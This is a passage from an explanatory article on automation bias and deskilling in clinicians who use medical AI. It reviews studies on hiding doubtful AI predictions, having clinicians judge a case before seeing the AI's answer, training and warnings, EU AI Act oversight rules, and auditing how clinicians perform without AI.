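| At least one supported the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supported it | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

It was usually sensible to trust a supported answer, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused physicians to switch. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

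### Hiding doubtful advice

Software could also hide its advice when that advice is likely to mislead. In a 2023 experiment published in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, 40 clinicians checked 200 knee scans for torn ligaments twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 AI-assisted readings, it corrected 833 mistakes and misled clinicians 132 times.

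The researchers then identified a range of AI scores, covering 16 of the 200 scans, in which advice was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated that hiding the advice on those scans would have reduced misled readings by 42%, from 132 to 77. Total mistakes would have fallen only from 290 to 265, improving accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, because clinicians would also have lost some of the corrections.

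Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the range and measured its benefit on the same readings. They also assumed that clinicians would answer a case with the AI's advice hidden just as they had in the session without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The AI made a separate prediction about each condition, so it could withhold one prediction and still show the others. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers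 to you" in place of predictions likely to be wrong.

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

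Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still left out 42% of needed treatments, the same share as when they saw the wrong predictions and a statistically significant increase over working without AI. Overall accuracy was 55% with the wrong predictions hidden and 62% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, leaving out a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

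When the model deferred, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have the condition, much as a radiologist might be reassured by an unmarked mammogram. Missed treatments rose even though everyone in this group had to select a statement before starting that said the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention towards other conditions. Tiredness could account for some of the rise, because the cases without AI always came first.

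False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by two among those who had. People may learn with experience how to interpret cases where the software flags nothing. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

The benefit would probably be smaller in a hospital than in this experiment. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and about nine in ten of the hidden predictions were wrong. Real software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong without those diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

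Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used a more realistic method of choosing which predictions to suppress. They trained a second model, an "auditor", to predict when the first would be wrong or uncertain, and tested it on emergency department records from two US hospitals. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians combined with the audited AI did better than clinicians alone.

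However, this was a computer simulation. The simulated clinicians always accepted the AI's prediction for some patients, such as elderly ones, and accepted it 20% of the time for the rest. They changed their assessment only when the AI rated a patient as sicker than they had thought, so a reassuring prediction could never mislead them. This means the simulation could not have reproduced the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found in real clinicians. The simulated clinicians also treated a hidden prediction as if the AI did not exist. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study how hidden predictions affect clinicians' trust and decisions.

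### Judging the case first

Another common recommendation is that clinicians reach their own view before they see the AI's. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, passes on this advice for teaching. Clinicians who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's, and they also get some practice.

Cabitza and colleagues pooled six experiments in which participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their first answer 72% of the time.

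Committing to an answer may have made participants reluctant to change it, but no group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiments can't show whether the order mattered. Other factors clearly had an influence, because participants switched to the AI's answer in 13% of disagreements about knee scans and 44% about spinal X-rays, although both experiments used the same order. Participants' accuracy also improved in two experiments where the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look.

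Cabitza and colleagues classed reliance as appropriate in only 28% of decisions. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, they counted the decision as appropriate only if the clinician became more confident, so the other 72% can include correct decisions.

The language-model trial by Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to judge cases before or after seeing the model's advice, and those who judged first did not score higher on average. Judging first is supposed to help most when the advice is wrong, but the trial used the model's ordinary advice, which was mostly good, so the average score is weak evidence of whether it does. The trial also did not measure whether either order better preserved the physicians' ability to work alone.

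### Training and warnings

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training in AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

The knee-scan experiment has the same limitation. Its researchers told every clinician how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to depend on it when its confidence was low. Even so, when the AI was wrong on a scan a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician gave the wrong answer with AI about a quarter of the time. Misleading advice was most common in the low-confidence range the warning covered. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers later interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious.

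These results show that a warning does not eliminate automation bias, but it may have prevented some errors. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had all heard that alerts could be wrong, so that experiment can't show whether the warning helped either. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would need to withhold it from some participants at random.

The European Union's AI Act nevertheless addresses awareness and training in two articles, described in *Beyond Automation*, an October 2026 paper on medical responsibility. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Beyond Automation* adds that clinicians need enough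 time and information to challenge a recommendation. The Act's requirements are not evidence that training or awareness reduces errors.

### Practising without AI

In a theoretical framework, Greengrass proposes periodically checking how clinicians perform with the AI switched off. The framework excludes procedural skills and purely perceptual tasks, so it would not apply directly to finding polyps.

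Two of the colonoscopy studies offer an unplanned test of whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without the software, and their unaided detection still fell. Unaided detection did not fall at the Japanese centre, where half of the rooms had AI. If the decline in Poland was deskilling, regular work without AI did not prevent it. But neither study included doctors who used AI for every patient, so the practice may have prevented a larger loss.

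Hospitals could audit unaided performance without waiting for such a trial, but they would need a lot of data. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one in a single endoscopist, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of unaided colonoscopies needed in each period is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

The 19 Polish endoscopists together contributed only 795 colonoscopies from the period before AI. An audit of this kind could detect a decline across a large department, but an apparent decline in one doctor would often be due to chance.

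An audit could also change what clinicians record. Greengrass argues that they may hide their doubts if they think a record of their reasoning could later count against them. Greengrass therefore wants to keep records used for learning separate from judgements of competence.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the US health system Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. These policies are reasonable precautions, but hospitals can adopt them without knowing whether they preserve skills.

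Hospital leaders also disagree about how much clinical skill needs preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health asking "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved enough for surgeons to deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

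Chehade's example is a good argument against preserving every old skill. It gives less reason to accept losing the ability to recognise a cancer on a mammogram, because a radiologist needs that ability to notice when the software has missed one.
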